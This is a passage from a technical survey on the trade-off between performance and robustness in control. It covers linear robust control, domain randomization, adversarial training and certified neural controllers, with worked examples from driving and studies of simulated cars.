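The one-state car $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ shows why. Its best linear gain has an amplification of $\sqrt 2$. To see whether any policy can do better, let an opponent choose $w_t$ and pay $\gamma^2 w_t^2$ for it. Working backwards from the last step, let $p\,x^2$ be the worst remaining cost minus what the opponent pays. One step earlier, the coefficient is

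$$p' = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + 1/p - 1/\gamma^2}.$$

At the last step, $p = 1$. With $\gamma^2 = 1.9$, just below the linear optimum of 2, $p$ is 1.68 one step earlier and 1.94 two steps earlier. Since 1.94 exceeds $\gamma^2$, the opponent can raise the total without limit. At every step, the calculation finds the best numerical command for the current state without assuming that a linear rule produces it, so the result also covers neural networks and policies that remember the whole trip.

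The same reasoning applies to LQR and to the adversarial cost of Lee and colleagues when the full state is measured. When the plant is linear and known and the noise is Gaussian, LQG is also optimal among all causal policies, not just linear ones. A neural policy can at best match these controllers on the objective each one minimises.

Khargonekar, Poolla and co-authors also found such a limit for unstructured uncertainty, where the model error can be any dynamics up to a given size. A nonlinear or time-varying controller cannot keep a system stable under a larger set of these errors than the best linear controller can. Intuitively, the set is so varied that a finite amount of driving rules out very little of it.

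### Uncertain parameters

Varying a controller's settings over time can, however, improve robustness when the uncertainty consists of a few fixed parameters. In 1985, Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum showed that linear controllers whose settings vary periodically can tolerate more uncertainty in a plant's gain than controllers with fixed settings.

A small example makes the advantage easy to check. Take the unstable plant $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + b\,u_t$, where $b$ is either 1 or $-1$ and the controller does not know which. No linear controller with fixed settings stabilises both versions, even with an internal memory of any size. Write the controller's transfer function as $n(z)/d(z)$. The loop is stable only if all roots of

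$$(z-2)\,d(z) - b\,n(z)$$

lie inside the unit circle, and such a polynomial, scaled to have a positive leading coefficient, is positive at $z = 2$. But at $z = 2$ it equals $-b\,n(2)$, which cannot be positive for both values of $b$.

A controller that alternates between $u = 2x$ and $u = -2x$ multiplies the state by $2 + 2b$ at one step and by $2 - 2b$ at the next. One of these factors is zero for either value of $b$, so the state reaches zero within two steps.

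This controller performs worse than one designed with $b$ known, because the other factor is 4. If random noise of variance 1 also acts on the plant, the average variance of the state is 9, compared with 1 when $b$ is known. A policy with memory can send one large command, detect which way the state moves, and then use the right gain. Over a long run, its average variance comes close to 1.

A car's steering never reverses its effect, but the strength of that effect depends on the tyres and the road. The lowest mu that a linear controller can achieve is therefore not a hard limit on a neural policy when the uncertainty is a constant parameter that the policy can identify.

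### What past frames and commands reveal

Memory can help a policy both identify the plant and recover its state. In a noise-free linear system with $n$ state variables, $n$ consecutive measurements and the commands between them are enough to determine the current state, provided every part of the state eventually affects the measurements.

Take a car whose sideways position $y$ and sideways velocity $v$ follow

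$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \rho\, v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + b\,u_t.$$

The policy receives only the position. With $b$ known, two positions give the earlier velocity, $v_{t-1} = (y_t - y_{t-1})/\rho$. The current velocity also includes the effect of the last command, $b\,u_{t-1}$, which does not show up in the position until the next frame. A stack of frames without past commands therefore gives a velocity one step out of date. The policy could try to reconstruct its last command from the frames used to choose it, but the oldest of those frames has left the stack.

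If $b$ is unknown, the policy needs a third frame and another past command. The three positions give two velocities that differ by $b\,u_{t-2}$. Dividing this difference by $u_{t-2}$ gives $b$, unless that command was zero.

Even this simple car requires some memory. If the command is a fixed multiple of the current position, $u_t = -k\,y_t$, the closed loop is unstable for every $k$. Adding a multiple of the change since the previous frame can stabilise it. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a controller with an internal state can stabilise some linear plants that no memoryless controller can. A controller that acts on a window of past measurements is also more capable than a memoryless one, but the number of parameters to learn usually grows with the length of the window.

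### Why noise calls for longer memory

Two frames from a real camera are rarely enough to estimate sideways velocity. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and each position reading has an independent error of 5 cm. A velocity computed from two consecutive frames has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is far too large to steer by. If the velocity is constant, fitting a line through four consecutive frames reduces the error to 0.45 m/s, and fitting one through twenty reduces it to 0.04 m/s. Four frames spread evenly over the same period as those twenty, about one second, give an error of 0.07 m/s, so the spacing of the frames can matter as much as their number.

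Longer windows help less when the quantity itself keeps changing. The simplest case is $x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t$ with measurements $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where $w_t$ has variance 1 and $v_t$ has variance $R$. The Kalman filter updates its estimate by

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_{t-1} + L\,(y_t - \hat x_{t-1}), \qquad L = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4R}}{2}.$$

Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself shows that a measurement $j$ steps old has weight $L(1-L)^j$. The total weight on everything older than the latest four frames is $(1-L)^4$.

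| Sensor noise variance $R$ | Gain $L$ | Weight beyond four frames | Mean squared error, Kalman filter | Mean squared error, best average of four frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2% | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 28% | 2.70 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 67% | 9.51 | 25.9 |

When process and sensor noise have equal variance, a four-frame stack is almost as accurate as the filter. When the sensor noise variance is 100 times the process noise variance, the stack's mean squared error is 2.7 times the filter's, and it would take 30 frames to capture 95% of the filter's weight. A policy with a four-frame stack may therefore do well in clear weather and much worse in fog, even if the designer trains it for both.

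The Kalman filter uses the whole history while storing only one number, $\hat x$. A recurrent policy can do the same in principle, and the LQG controller is itself a recurrent policy with a linear update. The advantage of a frame stack is that a single bad reading drops out after a fixed number of steps, because the stack holds only the most recent frames.

### Learning a controller that uses its history

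Training may not find a good policy with memory even if one exists. When a controller measures the full state of a linear plant, gradient descent on the LQR cost leads to the global optimum. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that this is generally not true when the controller measures only part of the state. The stabilising controllers may even form separate regions, so that small steps cannot get from one region to another without passing through controllers that do not stabilise the plant. Their algorithm provably finds a stabilising memoryless controller if one exists, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

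A designer can instead estimate a model from recorded inputs and outputs, then compute an LQG controller for it. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to do this for stable plants. The first treats the estimated model as correct. The bound on its excess cost shrinks with the square of the model error, but the controller may fail to stabilise the real plant if the error is too large. The second designs for every plant within the estimated error. This guarantees stability, but the bound on its excess cost shrinks only in proportion to the error.

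Zheng and colleagues call this a trade-off between optimality and robustness. They compare upper bounds for two particular methods, so their result does not rule out a third method with both the better rate and the guarantee.

Their analysis also shows why more history is not always better. They model the plant's response to its last $T$ inputs, and with $N$ samples the excess cost scales as

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt N} + r^T,$$

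where $r$, a number below 1, measures how slowly the plant forgets. A short history leaves out part of the response, and a long one has more coefficients to estimate. If $r = 0.9$ and all constants are 1, the best $T$ is about 22 steps with 10,000 samples and 44 with a million. This is the length of history in the model, not in the controller, but a policy trained on a long frame stack probably faces a similar problem.

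The evidence on what recurrent memory does in trained neural networks is experimental. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and video games, and let each policy keep its memory while it repeated the same task. Once a policy had solved the task, its internal state settled into a repeating cycle. When they disturbed the internal state or the environment, the policy soon returned to the cycle, whereas small disturbances grew in untrained networks.

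A recurrent policy adds its own dynamics to the control loop, and those dynamics could be unstable. But Li, Wu and colleagues think the cycles in these experiments arose partly because the environment restarted repeatedly. A car on an open road does not repeat its trip every few seconds, so its policy's memory may behave differently.

### Identifying the road

In the dry and wet road example, a fixed gain of 1.5 accumulates a loss of 25 over 100 steps. A policy that uses this gain only for the first ten steps, until it has identified the road, accumulates a loss of 2.5. On a longer trip, its loss stays at 2.5 while that of the fixed gain keeps growing. The trade-off between the two roads then applies only during the short period when the policy is identifying the road.

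This assumes that the road does not change. Suppose it changes every 20 steps, and the policy keeps using the old gain for the ten steps it needs to detect each change. Each of those ten steps has a cost of 1, four times the cost with the fixed compromise gain of 1.5. Over 100 steps the total cost is 42.5, so the policy with memory does worse than the fixed gain. Memory is more likely to help with mass, which rarely changes during a trip, than with friction, which can change within metres.

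Ten steps may also be too few to tell a wet road from a dry one. Suppose the car follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$, with $b = 1$ on a dry road and $b = 0.5$ on a wet one. The controller needs about $64\,\sigma^2/u^2$ steps to estimate $b$ precisely enough that the midpoint, 0.75, is two standard errors away, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $u$ the size of the commands. If $\sigma = u$, this is 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds at 20 commands per second. Doubling the size of the commands cuts this to 16 steps.

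On a straight road, a good policy hardly steers, so it learns almost nothing about the surface until the next bend. It could steer or brake a little to test the grip, but this would lower its nominal performance. Gentle tests may not be enough, since the maximum grip available in an emergency is hard to estimate from how tyres behave at small angles.

### Theory of domain randomization

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return a policy with memory can lose when it has to identify the car it controls. They assume that the real car matches one of $M$ simulators and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the best average return. The sim-to-real gap is the return this policy loses on the real car compared with a policy designed for that car.

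Their argument starts from a simpler policy that first identifies the simulator, then drives optimally, and is assumed to lose at most $C$ on every simulator. Ideal domain randomization finds the policy with the lowest average loss, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$. Losses cannot be negative, so the policy loses at most $MC$ on any one of the $M$ equally likely simulators. On the two roads, where $C = 2.5$ over 100 steps, it loses at most 5 on either road.

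How $C$ grows with the length of the trip, $H$, depends on how different the simulators are. If each pair differs clearly in at least one situation that the policy can visit, the gap grows only like a power of $\log H$. If some are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but confusing them also costs little per step. The gap then grows at most like

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ is the longest time, on average, that the car needs to get from any state to any other. A trip 100 times as long has roughly ten times the total loss, so the loss per step falls about tenfold. Without memory, the policy cannot achieve this in the worst case. A fixed gain on the two roads, for instance, keeps losing the same amount at every step.

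Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some sets of simulators, every policy, even one that remembers everything, loses at least an amount proportional to $\sqrt{DMH}$ on one of them. Identification can make the trade-off much smaller, but it cannot remove it in these cases.

The upper bound is too loose to predict how a real car will perform. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$. If $D = 100$, $M = 10$ and the constants are 1, the bound drops below $H$ only after about 200 million steps, or four months of continuous driving at 20 steps per second.

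The bound gets looser still when parameters such as friction vary continuously, because it is then divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real car. If "close" means within a twentieth of the range in either direction for each of four independent parameters, that probability is 1 in 10,000. Widening the ranges lowers that probability further. This fits the experience that very wide randomization can hurt, but an upper bound does not prove that a policy with memory must lose performance.

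For driving, the most restrictive assumption is that the car can get from any state to any other in a limited time, which a crash violates. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, even for the best policy with memory. A policy that detects ice only by taking the first bend too fast may crash before it can use that information. To avoid this, it has to approach the bend slowly enough for ice, even when the road is dry.

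## Reinforcement learning tested on plants whose best controller is known

The best neural driving policy is unknown, so a lower score after robust training may reflect either a real trade-off between performance and robustness or poor training. For small linear plants, an engineer can compute the best nominal controller, and sometimes the best robust one, and compare the trained policy with them.

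For the one-state car $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, suppose adversarial training ends at a gain of 1.1. Compared with the LQR gain, this lowers the worst-case amplification from 1.90 to 1.65 but raises the nominal cost from 1.62 to 2.23. A gain of 0.758 gives practically the same amplification at a nominal cost of 1.67, so only about 0.05 of the 0.61 cost increase is needed for the added robustness, and the rest arises because training did not find the better gain.

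### Doyle's example

When a controller measures the full state, LQR has good stability margins. In continuous time with a single command, the loop stays stable if the plant's gain falls by half or rises without limit. In 1978, John Doyle showed that LQG guarantees no stability margins when the controller has only noisy partial measurements.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses an unstable plant with two states, of which the controller measures one and sends ten commands per second. The optimal controller has a cost of $1.373 \times 10^5$. The loop is stable only if the plant's gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its assumed value, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than modeled makes it unstable. The phase margin is 0.070 degrees. A delay of 0.2 milliseconds causes about that much lag in a signal at one cycle per second.

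The continuous-time version shows where the fragility comes from. Let $q$ be the penalty on the state and $\sigma$ the variance of the process noise, with the command penalty and sensor noise set to 1. The LQR and Kalman gains are multiples of

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If the plant's actual gain is $m$ times the assumed one, stability requires $1 - fd\,(m-1) > 0$, or

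$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 1000$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 33.7, and the upper limit on $m$ is 1.0009. A heavier penalty on errors or stronger process noise raises the gains and narrows the margin towards zero.

### What policy search finds

Venkataraman and Seiler then treated control of the plant as a reinforcement-learning problem. They used a small linear recurrent policy with two internal states and four adjustable parameters. Policies of this form include the optimal LQG controller. The algorithm started from 30,000 random parameter settings, took 100 gradient steps from each and kept the best result.

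That policy had a cost of $1.488 \times 10^5$, which is 8.3% above the optimum. It tolerated gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and had a phase margin of 0.331 degrees. The policy was more robust than the LQG controller but still far too fragile for a real machine.

The learned policy was fragile because its objective did not penalize being close to instability. The algorithm computed each cost and gradient exactly from the plant's equations, rather than estimating them from simulated runs as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so sampling error cannot explain the fragility. The policy's memory did not help either, because training never required the policy to control a different plant.

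In this example, better training makes the policy less robust. The policy had a small extra margin because training stopped short of the optimum, and with enough training the search would converge to the LQG controller and lose that margin. Only the LQG controller achieves the minimum nominal cost, so any controller with wider margins has a higher nominal cost. The trained policy shows that tolerance to a 1% increase in the plant's gain can be achieved at a nominal cost no more than 8.3% above the minimum.

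In some of this literature, "robust" describes the learning process rather than the controller it produces. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it. They prove that on LQR problems, small errors in these steps leave the result close to the known optimum. On Doyle's plant, a learning process with that property would reliably find a controller that a 0.1% change in the plant can destabilise.

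### Perturbing the command during training

To remedy this, Venkataraman and Seiler multiply the command by $1+\delta$ during training. They draw new random values of $\delta$ between $-b$ and $b$ for each collection of data. This is domain randomization of a single parameter, the strength of the actuator. At $b = 0.1$ the multiplier ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and the LQG controller is unstable for about 90% of that range. Its average cost over long runs is therefore very large, so training moves away from it.

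The experiment used levels $b$ of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 searches at each. As $b$ rose, so did the cost and the disk margin, which measures how far gain and phase can change together. A disk margin of 1.31, for instance, allows the gain to vary between 0.76 and 1.31. Raising $b$ thus trades performance for robustness. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the added cost was necessary, because it compares the policies only with the nominal optimum and not with the lowest-cost controller that has the same margin.

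How much performance is lost by making a controller robust also depends on the plant. For the one-state car, a gain of 0.62 gives the lowest average cost under perturbations of up to 40%. This is almost exactly the LQR gain, so this robustness sacrifices almost no nominal performance.

Two simpler remedies work less well. Training with stronger process noise reduces the margins on Doyle's plant, as the formula for $d$ suggests. Lowering the penalty on state errors in the reward widens the margins, but the trade-off is much worse than the one the policy search found by accident. In the continuous-time version, reducing $f$ from 33.7 to 10 while keeping the Kalman filter raises the upper gain limit only from 1.0009 to 1.0030 and increases the original cost by 55%.

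The other test plant is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped vibration at 10 rad/s. The LQG controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 searches without perturbation, the trained policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085 and disk margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. Some policies therefore tolerated a gain error of about 1% and others far more, depending on the random starting points. Here too, perturbing the command raised both the margin and the cost.

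The trained policies here had three internal states, while the LQG controller has four. Some of their extra cost may therefore come from having fewer states and not from poor training. Comparing the policies with a known optimum can separate these two causes only if it is the optimum for the class of policies being trained.

### Training under a robustness constraint

In *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar study how gradient methods behave in mixed H2/H-infinity design, where the closed loop's H-infinity norm must stay below a limit $\gamma$.

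In ordinary LQR training, the cost goes to infinity as the gain approaches the edge of the stable region, so an algorithm that takes small enough steps and keeps lowering the cost never leaves that region. But the cost stays finite at the edge of the robustness constraint, so a step that lowers the cost can lead to a controller that violates the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues prove that two update rules, the natural gradient and the Gauss-Newton method, stay inside the limit without any explicit correction. The natural gradient rescales the gradient to account for how often the loop visits different states. When started just inside a limit of 15.45, both methods converged without exceeding it. The plain gradient method exceeded the limit and failed to converge, even with a step size of $10^{-7}$, though it converged on several other plants.

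For a plant with three states, the researchers compared the resulting gains with those from HIFOO, a software package that minimises the average cost directly and can settle at a local optimum. The H2 norm below is the square root of the average cost, and the HIFOO figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Limit $\gamma$ | H2 norm, natural gradient | Amplification, natural gradient | H2 norm, HIFOO | Amplification, HIFOO |
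|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.981 | 1.012 | 1.115 | 1.337 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 1.431 | 1.894 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 0.814 | 2.724 | 2.870 |

With the natural gradient, tightening the limit from 5 to 1 reduced the worst-case amplification by 20% and raised the H2 norm by 2.3%. A solver based on convex optimisation gave nearly identical values. With HIFOO, the same change more than doubled the H2 norm and doubled the worst-case amplification. Almost all of that loss came from the optimiser, so the HIFOO results alone could lead a reader to greatly overestimate how much performance this plant must lose to gain robustness. On three larger plants with looser limits, HIFOO found almost the same gains as the other methods.

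Meeting the limit requires an even smaller increase in the H2 norm than 2.3%. The gain found under a limit of 3 already keeps the amplification below 1, and its H2 norm is only 0.02% higher than in the first row. The natural-gradient method minimises an upper bound on the average cost, which moves the design further from the limit than necessary.

Another of the paper's examples shows a failure that doesn't show up in the nominal cost. The plant has two states, but the disturbance moves only one of them. The gain on the other state has no effect on the cost, so the plain gradient method can leave that gain at its initial value. The natural gradient found the right value in all 50 trials because the algorithm computed it from the plant's equations, which also cover states that the disturbance never reaches. A driving policy trained only on simulated trips has no such information about situations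 that never arise in those trips.

### Training against an opponent

The model-free mu synthesis of Keivan and colleagues, which came within 2% of ordinary D-K iteration, tests adversarial training against a known robust design. Their simulator has an extra input through which the opponent imitates model errors, and an algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the loop's worst-case amplification from simulated runs. It feeds a disturbance in, reverses the output in time, feeds that back in, and repeats until the signal approaches the most harmful disturbance.
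2. It sets a limit slightly above this estimate and trains the controller against an opponent within that limit. The new controller usually has a lower amplification, so the limit can come down, and the step repeats until it stops improving.
3. It adjusts the scaling $D$ by small trial changes.

The opponent has to learn its best response to the current controller before the controller changes again. If both learn at once by simple gradient steps, the method can fail. This problem could cause poor results in adversarial training generally, and it would be hard to detect without a known optimum.

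Five rounds needed about 2,500 controller updates, each with a full simulated run. The estimated amplification also tends to be too low, so the algorithm has to add a small allowance, which limits the final accuracy. Keivan and colleagues do not prove that the method converges.

Besides requiring the full state, the algorithm uses a scaling $D$ that is the same at all frequencies. This scaling is exact for model errors that vary over time, but it can require more robustness than necessary for errors that stay constant. The 2% refers only to robust performance, so the comparison doesn't measure how much nominal performance is lost.

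Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, used neural networks instead of linear gains to control a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their algorithm, RLAC, jointly trains a policy, an opponent that disturbs the cart, and a third network that serves as a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that should shrink over time. Training penalises the policy when this measure does not fall by enough, with an allowance that depends on the size of the disturbance.

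RLAC reached a final training return similar to those of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and RARL, an adversarial method. This suggests that RLAC gave up little nominal performance, although the returns of RLAC and RARL are an imperfect measure of it because they include the effects of disturbances from an opponent.

Han and colleagues then pushed the cart once per episode with a force of 80 to 120. The controllers could apply at most 20, and disturbances in training had not exceeded 5. RLAC dropped the pole less often than both learned alternatives. It also dropped it less often than two controllers that had the exact model, LQR and model predictive control (which plans each command by simulating ahead).

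They also varied the pole's length from 0.2 to 2.0 and the cart's mass from 0.4 to 2.0, after training with a length of 0.5 and a mass of 1. RLAC never dropped the pole in most of these combinations, whereas LQR did well only near the training values. With a short pole and a light cart, LQR was more robust than all three learned policies. RLAC's total cost was slightly higher than that of the other learned policies, but dropping the pole ends the episode, so a policy that fails early can accumulate less cost.

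The LQR controller is only a partial benchmark for this plant because the pole's dynamics are nonlinear and the force is limited. The theorem behind the "guarantee" in the paper's title assumes that the Lyapunov condition holds for all disturbances up to a stated size, but training enforces the condition only approximately and on sampled data.

### Certificates for a trained network

An engineer can replace the sampled check with a proof when a neural controller runs on a plant with a known model. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) does this by putting simple bounds on each neuron.

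A one-neuron policy for the one-state car shows the idea. Let $u = -1.2\tanh(x)$. While $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, $\tanh(x)$ equals $s\,x$ for some $s$ between 0.76 and 1. Without noise, the next error is

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 1.2\,s)\,x_t,$$

and the factor lies between $-0.20$ and 0.09. The error therefore shrinks to at most a fifth of its size at each step, whatever the exact shape of the function. If the real steering is $m$ times as effective as assumed, the factor becomes $1 - 1.2\,m\,s$. Its size stays below 1 for every permitted $s$ as long as $m$ is positive and below 1.67. The trained policy thus has a proven gain margin of 67% upward.

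Each neuron in a real network gets its own range of slopes, expressed as a quadratic constraint, which is an inequality that is quadratic in the neuron's input and output. A convex program then searches for a Lyapunov function that decreases at every step for all permitted slopes. If it finds one, it also returns an ellipsoid of starting states from which the car is certain to return to its path.

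Widening the range allows larger starting errors but loosens the slope bounds, and beyond some width the program finds no solution. The method also lets each neuron's slope vary independently, although in a real network the slopes change together. The proven margin can therefore be smaller than the actual one, and a failed search does not show that the loop is unstable.

The program represents unknown parts of the plant with integral quadratic constraints, which hold for sums over time and can describe delays, actuator dynamics and other errors that depend on past inputs. It can treat a known nonlinearity similarly. For a pendulum, it represents the difference between the angle and its sine as an uncertain element with a bounded slope. A designer could in principle do the same for tyre force at larger slip angles.

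The vehicle example is a car at 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h, with a linear model of its lateral error, heading error and the rates at which both change. The controller is a network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by policy gradient on randomly varying road curvature of up to 1/200 per metre. The analysis allowed any linear actuator error that adds at most 10% to the steering command, and it included the 30-degree limit on the steering angle. It showed that the loop is locally stable for every such error.

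Yin and colleagues ran the analysis with and without constraints that link each neuron's behaviour at successive steps. Including these constraints made the volume of the certified region about 1.9 times as large and let the program handle neuron inputs of up to 1.4 instead of 0.67. It also made the computation longer, because the constraints add one state per neuron, which meant 64 states on top of the car's four. A network that processes camera images has far more neurons and would add far more states.

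The certificate covers a straight road at constant speed, with all four states measured and tyres that respond linearly. The example includes no nominal cost, so it doesn't show whether making the network robust reduced its performance. The network could be compared with LQR and a mu design on this linear model.

More recent work builds the guarantee into the design instead of checking finished networks. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses quadratic constraints to design a controller for a loop that contains a neural network, but the results are more conservative. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) bases its guarantees on dissipativity, the property that a system cannot release more of a suitably defined energy than it has stored and received. An H-infinity bound is a special case, so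 dissipativity can certify performance as well as stability.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together, so that the guarantee covers performance on every plant in the uncertainty set. It uses ordinary quadratic constraints and leaves to future work the integral quadratic constraints that Yin and colleagues needed for the car's actuator.

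*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies incremental robustness, which concerns the distance between any two trajectories of a feedback loop rather than the distance to a single equilibrium. Such a guarantee suits driving better because a car on a winding road never settles at the single equilibrium that the straight-road analysis assumes.

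## Driving simulations that compare standard and robust training

No optimal policy is known for steering from camera images or driving through traffic, so researchers who use driving simulators compare trained policies with one another. A robust policy may therefore seem better on every measure only because the standard policy was weak.

### Networks that imitate a human driver

The clearest performance loss comes from networks trained to drive by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 networks on three robot tasks, including driving. The driving networks learned to predict the curvature of the road ahead from camera images recorded while a person drove a car around a test track in summer and winter. During adversarial training, an attack altered each image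 to increase the network's error, shifting each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255, a change people can barely see.

Each network then steered a car in VISTA, a simulator based on recorded driving data. Every combination of network type and budget had 400 runs, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training data contained no autumn or night images. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

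Most networks trained without attacks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. Heavier adversarial training led to more crashes, and at the larger budgets no network drove safely. No adversarially trained network handled the autumn and night conditions, and standard training gave the best results across the four conditions. At large budgets, a network with 7.7 million parameters performed better than one with 440,000, as did a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Smoother activation functions, which had helped in image classification, made the driving worse.

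These runs included no attacks on the camera. The results therefore show how much adversarial training worsened ordinary driving, and that resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to a new season. They don't show how many crashes the training would prevent during an attack. The researchers also don't mention repeating the training runs for the driving task, so some of the smaller differences between network types may be due to chance.

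A year earlier, in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect such errors. They generalise adversarial training by choosing sets of inputs, called safety domains, and training until the worst loss inside them is below a threshold $\delta$. If the loss on the training data stays at or above $\delta$, as they assume, the expected loss is at least as large outside the domains as inside them.

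The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The theorem also compares two groups of inputs to the same network, not a robust network with a standard one, so it doesn't establish that adversarial training must make a car drive worse.

### The trade-off in image classification

The idea that robustness reduces accuracy came to robotics from image classification. According to the 2022 paper by Lechner and colleagues, Tsipras and co-authors were the first to study it, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). TRADES, a 2019 method, combines the ordinary training loss with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its best network classified 89% of the images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark correctly, compared with 96% for standard training. Bubeck and Sellke later proved that smoothly fitting $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each takes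 at least about $nd$ parameters. Each camera image in the driving task contains 23,040 numbers, so by this count the largest driving network could smoothly fit only about 330 images. Real road images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so the true requirement may be much lower. Still, the theorem suggests that a larger network would recover some of the lost accuracy.

Another of the 2022 tasks, in which networks classified hand gestures that switch a mobile robot on and off, supports this. The researchers ran training five times for each setting. They measured ordinary accuracy on newly collected images, and accuracy under attack on held-out images from the original set, which the attacks changed by up to 8 grey levels.

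| Network and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarial, budget 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet50, adversarial, budget 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Small vision transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial, budget 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

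The ResNet50 trained with a budget of 8 did worse on both measures than the one trained with a budget of 4, so the heavier training brought no benefit on either. Some larger ResNets failed completely. Their accuracy was about 42% without attack and 44% under attack, roughly what a network would get if it output "idle" for every image. Such a network would be perfectly robust, since its output does not depend on the image.

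The large transformer did not trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. Adversarial training that also perturbed the network's weights raised its accuracy under attack by 69 points and its ordinary accuracy by 3, though the 3-point gain is within the variation between training runs. Its ordinary accuracy was still lower than that of the small transformer, which reached 94.1% with standard training.

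Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a fraction $p$ of the images, the ResNet50 with a budget of 4 beats the standard one only when $p$ is above 25%. The large transformer with weight perturbation beats the standard small one when $p$ is above 5.5%. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the nominal loss still outweighs the benefit, which is reasonable for a robot that rarely faces attacks. These figures suggest that the loss had become much smaller, at least in this task.

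They expected that larger transformers and further combinations of methods might close the gap entirely. Some recent driving systems, including TerraTransfer (2026), discussed below, use large pretrained vision networks. But TerraTransfer's main benchmark contains no pixel attacks, so it doesn't test this prediction.

### When robust training seems to improve everything

In reinforcement learning, some researchers report that robust training improves both performance and safety. An early example is *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019). The simulated car kept or changed lanes on a straight, empty three-lane road while an opponent disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values. The paper compares a standard policy with four adversarially trained ones,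 using 500 runs per policy, and does not mention training any policy more than once.

In the usual zero-sum game, the opponent gains whatever the driver loses, so its best move is almost always to apply the largest disturbance allowed. Ma and colleagues found that this could make the driver too cautious, leave it stuck after early failures, or teach it to handle only the largest disturbances, so they gave the opponent a bonus for smaller ones. In their most successful version, each side also trained against the average of the other's past behaviour.

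This policy had no collisions under heavy random disturbances or against a new opponent trained specifically to defeat it. It also earned the highest reward when the random disturbances were strongest. The standard policy's reward fell quickly as the new opponent improved.

The results were less favourable when the researchers changed the car itself. They limited how fast the steering angle could change in one test and varied the distance between the axles in another, with random disturbances in both. The best robust policy crashed less often than the standard one but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other robust policies did worse on both measures. Every test included disturbances, so the paper doesn't show how much nominal performance these policies lost.

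The standard policy seems to have been well trained. It learned from 60 million samples and had no collisions while the new opponent was still weak. The robust policies may have been trained less well. Those trained with RARL, the standard adversarial method, started from an earlier version of the standard policy and learned from another 8 million samples, while the standard policy received another 40 million. The researchers had matched training time, but much of RARL's went into training the opponent. They attribute the poor results to training that settled on a bad equilibrium, but the smaller amount of data may also have contributed. They could have checked this by computing a nearly optimal controller for an empty road with a simple, known car model.

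He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, report no loss of nominal performance. Their agent changed lanes and adjusted its speed on a highway in the traffic simulator SUMO. During training, an adversary disturbed both its observations and the modelled behaviour of its surroundings. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested every agent for 100 episodes. The test attacks altered only the observations. The table shows how much higher the robust agent's return was than each alternative's.

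| Compared with | Normal traffic, no attack | Dense traffic, no attack | Dense traffic, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 22% | 79% | 7,670% |
| PPO | 7% | 47% | 2,666% |
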